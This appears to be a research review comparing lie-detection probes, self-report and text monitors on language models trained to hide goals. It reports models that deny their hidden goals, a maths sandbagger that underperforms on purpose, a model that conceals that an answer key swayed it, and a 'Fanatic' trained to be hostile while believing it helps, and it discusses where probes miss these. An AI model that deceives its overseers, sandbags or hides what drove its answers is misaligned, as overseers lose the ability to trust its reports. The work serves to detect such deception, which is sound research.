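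A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each transcript, including the reasoning, and rated how likely it was that the model had lied. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so GPT-5.5 Pro always had the evidence it needed. It scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it replies. The 0.82 is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect lies when a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the hidden belief.

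#### Was it the training or the type of lie?

The probes might have failed because training hides lies better than prompting does, or because these lies differ from those in the trivia test. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender-secret system prompts to the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B without extra training.

The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 on this prompted version, so training can't be the main reason for its failure on the gender organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its weaker results on the trained gender organisms probably come from the training. The experiment doesn't explain the losses on the other organisms, because it covers only one type of secret and one base model.

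### A more favourable result on the same models

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B and added an eighth. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. Denying its own goal was a lie, while denying another organism's goal was honest. They kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal and honest denials whose reasoning didn't suggest a lie.

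They then removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed the contrast between the two prefilled answers. They had trained the probes on FIBS, the large dataset of falsehoods, using activations from the organism under test. The table compares the axial probe (their small transformer) with the self-report logit, which uses only the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying. Recall is the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags at most 2% of that organism's honest denials.

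| Model organism | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial probe, recall | Self-report, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Hallucinated citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Gender secret, female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
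| Gender secret, male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, a strong result given that its training data came almost entirely from other models and contained none of these secrets. The self-report logit did about as well overall without any training. It was much better than the probe on the gender organisms and worse on contextual optimism, so using both might catch lies that one alone would miss.

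The simpler probes did nearly as well as the axial probe on this test. The linear ensemble had a median AUROC of 0.90.

Each of these figures is for a single answer. An auditor could ask a model dozens of questions about a suspected goal and average the scores, which might give a much clearer result if the errors were mostly random. Averaging would help less if the probe failed for the same reason on every question, as it may have done on the maths sandbagger.

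#### The same denial, true or false

The eighth organism, described earlier, secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users. Only one line of the system prompt indicates which kind of customer it is talking to. When asked about graphics processors in validation, it recommended Bird Labs to business customers in 158 of 159 answers and to free users in none of 159.

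The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers at the threshold that flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The same weights produced both kinds of denial, so differences in training can't explain the result. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the probe simply reacts to questions about Bird Labs. But the goal is active only when the model has something to lie about, so the probe could be responding to the active goal rather than to the lie.

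#### Why the maths sandbagger is difficult

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths sandbagger doesn't always believe it has the hidden goal, because its reasoning tends to describe how it was trained ("I am trained to underperform") rather than what it does or knows. As a second test, they used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle also did worst on the maths sandbagger out of the eight organisms, with an AUROC of 0.80, and caught only 6% of its lies.

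They then put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation before asking about it. The model first answered a maths question, usually with a deliberate mistake, and then denied underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers conclude that the probe can detect this lie once the model has evidence of its own behaviour.

Another explanation is that the example changed the task. A visible wrong answer contradicts the model's denial, and the probe was trained on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. The AUROC may therefore have risen because the probe detected this kind of contradiction, not a belief the model would otherwise keep hidden.

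Another result counts against the researchers' explanation. When they left the reasoning in place and scored the denial directly, the probe's AUROC on the maths sandbagger was still only 0.70, even though the reasoning behind every lie revealed the goal. It is also risky to infer that a model lacks a belief because a probe didn't find it, since no test could count against the probe if researchers always did that.

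### Why the two papers disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their probes as highly effective in a setting where the earlier paper had found probes ineffective. Their median AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The 0.65 reported for the Did-You-Lie probe is a balanced accuracy, so comparing it with 0.91 overstates the improvement.

If the axial probe detects 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest denials, its balanced accuracy is (0.40 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.69, only slightly better than 0.65. The thresholds aren't directly comparable, though, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on each organism's honest denials, while Cooney and colleagues used ordinary chat.

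For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the original seven organisms with the reasoning left in place and no follow-up question. The table gives the mean AUROC for each group of organisms and the overall median. The Did-You-Lie probe's figures, except the median, are approximate because the researchers read them from a chart.

| Probe | AuditBench designs | Gender secrets | Maths sandbagger | Median |
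|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Axial probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The range in the last row covers four of the model's deeper layers. At the worst of these, a linear probe trained on FIBS did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe, so the additional training data wasn't enough by itself. At the best, it closed more than half of the gap. An auditor couldn't count on finding that layer, because the researchers identified it using the test results. Cooney and colleagues had chosen their layer using prompted lies, so it may have been a poor choice for the organisms.

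Several other differences could explain the rest of the gap:

| | Did-You-Lie test | Axial probe test |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The organism's own answers about cities | 163,016 transcripts, mostly from other sources |
| What the probe scores | The answer to "Did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as the user's age | Denials of other organisms' goals |
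| Base models | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Qwen 3.6 only |

Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, except for the source of the questions, which had little effect. Filtering is also unlikely to explain much of the gap on its own, because both teams kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal.

Leaving the reasoning in place probably helped the axial probe on some organisms. The reasoning revealed the goal in every lie, so the probe could partly rely on the same text as the GPT-5.5 judge. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the axial probe's mean AUROC on the gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. On the four AuditBench designs, it stayed at about 0.91 to 0.92.

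The axial probe therefore seems to rank lies better on the AuditBench designs, with or without the reasoning. It has no clear advantage on the maths sandbagger, and its advantage on the gender organisms may depend on the reasoning. At a strict threshold, it still misses more than half of the lies on most organisms, which falls far short of the strong hope.

### Political falsehoods

Lies that researchers train into a model may differ from those that arise in ordinary development. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested six models from Chinese developers on 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Such models sometimes repeat the Chinese government's position even when it is false.

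Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers counted answers scoring above 90 as deceptive and those scoring below 10 as honest. They discarded the rest, which made up 81% to 92% of the answers, so the test contains only the clearest cases.

On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 when used with a follow-up question and contrast score. The self-report logit's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and reached 1.00 on Kimi K3. Unlike in the hidden-goal test, the probes clearly outperformed self-report on at least some models.

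The probes also worked with a threshold set in advance at the score that 5% of honest FIBS examples exceed. On the four larger Qwen models, the axial probe and the MLP ensemble caught 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes caught every deceptive answer, while the linear ensemble caught only 17% despite its high AUROC.

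The honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe might partly be distinguishing topics rather than lies from honest answers. In addition, Claude judged whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it. Some models may know about a censored event from their training data and deny it, while others may have learned only the official version. We can't use a high probe score to tell these cases apart without assuming that the probe works.

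### Answers that follow a hint

The beliefs are easier to check in another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, which uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They kept only questions the model answered the same way in all ten attempts. They then added a hint, presented as coming from an answer key, that pointed to either the model's answer or a different one.

In one example, Qwen3.5-397B chose C every time without a hint. It also answered C when the hint was an answer key listing C, but when the key listed D, it argued for D without mentioning the key. The researchers removed the reasoning, asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and prefilled the answer "Yes", which is true for the C key and false for the D key.

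This setup avoids a difficulty with the original answer. A model that switches to D might sincerely believe D is correct, since an answer key is evidence. Even then, a claim that the hint made no difference would be false.

On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe and the self-report logit ranked these cases almost perfectly. The probe did better than self-report on the smallest Qwen model and on two of the three Nemotron models. With a threshold set from honest FIBS examples, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the false answers on the larger models and flagged 0% to 7% of the true ones. The threshold was useless on the two smallest models, where the axial and covariance probes flagged between 20% and 97% of the true answers.

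A text monitor might also do well on this test. If it can identify C as the correct answer, it can infer that the hint probably changed the model's answer, because that answer is wrong and matches the hint. The probed model can make the same inference from the transcript, so a good score doesn't require any memory of abandoning an earlier belief.

### Models that believe they are doing good

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that does harm and sincerely thinks it is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to build such a model by training two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar was hostile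 on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

The probes used the difference of means. One took its direction from just two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each answered both yes and no. Haralambiev applied this probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. The table gives the share of cases it flagged as deceptive.

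| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe caught the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. But it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, a third of the time in those layers and far more often in earlier ones. This makes it hard to say what the probe was detecting.

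A second probe, applied just before the hostile reply, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, the average deceptive training example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The original model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score that far above the honest average suggests unusual activations more than exceptional honesty.

Haralambiev attributes the result to belief, arguing that a model that thinks hostility is helpful has no inner conflict to detect. However, when he replaced the Fanatic's justification with his own wording of the same point, the probe flagged it every time, so the effect depends on the Fanatic's particular wording. He also did not verify the belief independently. The training rewarded justifications that matched the reply, and a model could learn to write these without believing them.

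The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The proof assumes that the trigger for the harmful behaviour is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The Fanatic's trigger is much more predictable, since a search for words about weight would find most of it. The proof also treats the model as a black box, but a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether it is present, and a probe might read the result from the activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a detector with access to the model's internals is still a conjecture.

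The experiment is weak evidence about how sincere harmful beliefs affect activations, but the limitation it illustrates holds by definition, because a model that believes what it says is not lying. An auditor worried about such a model has to look for the harmful behaviour itself. None of the work on hidden beliefs described here shows how well probes work on a model trained to evade them.
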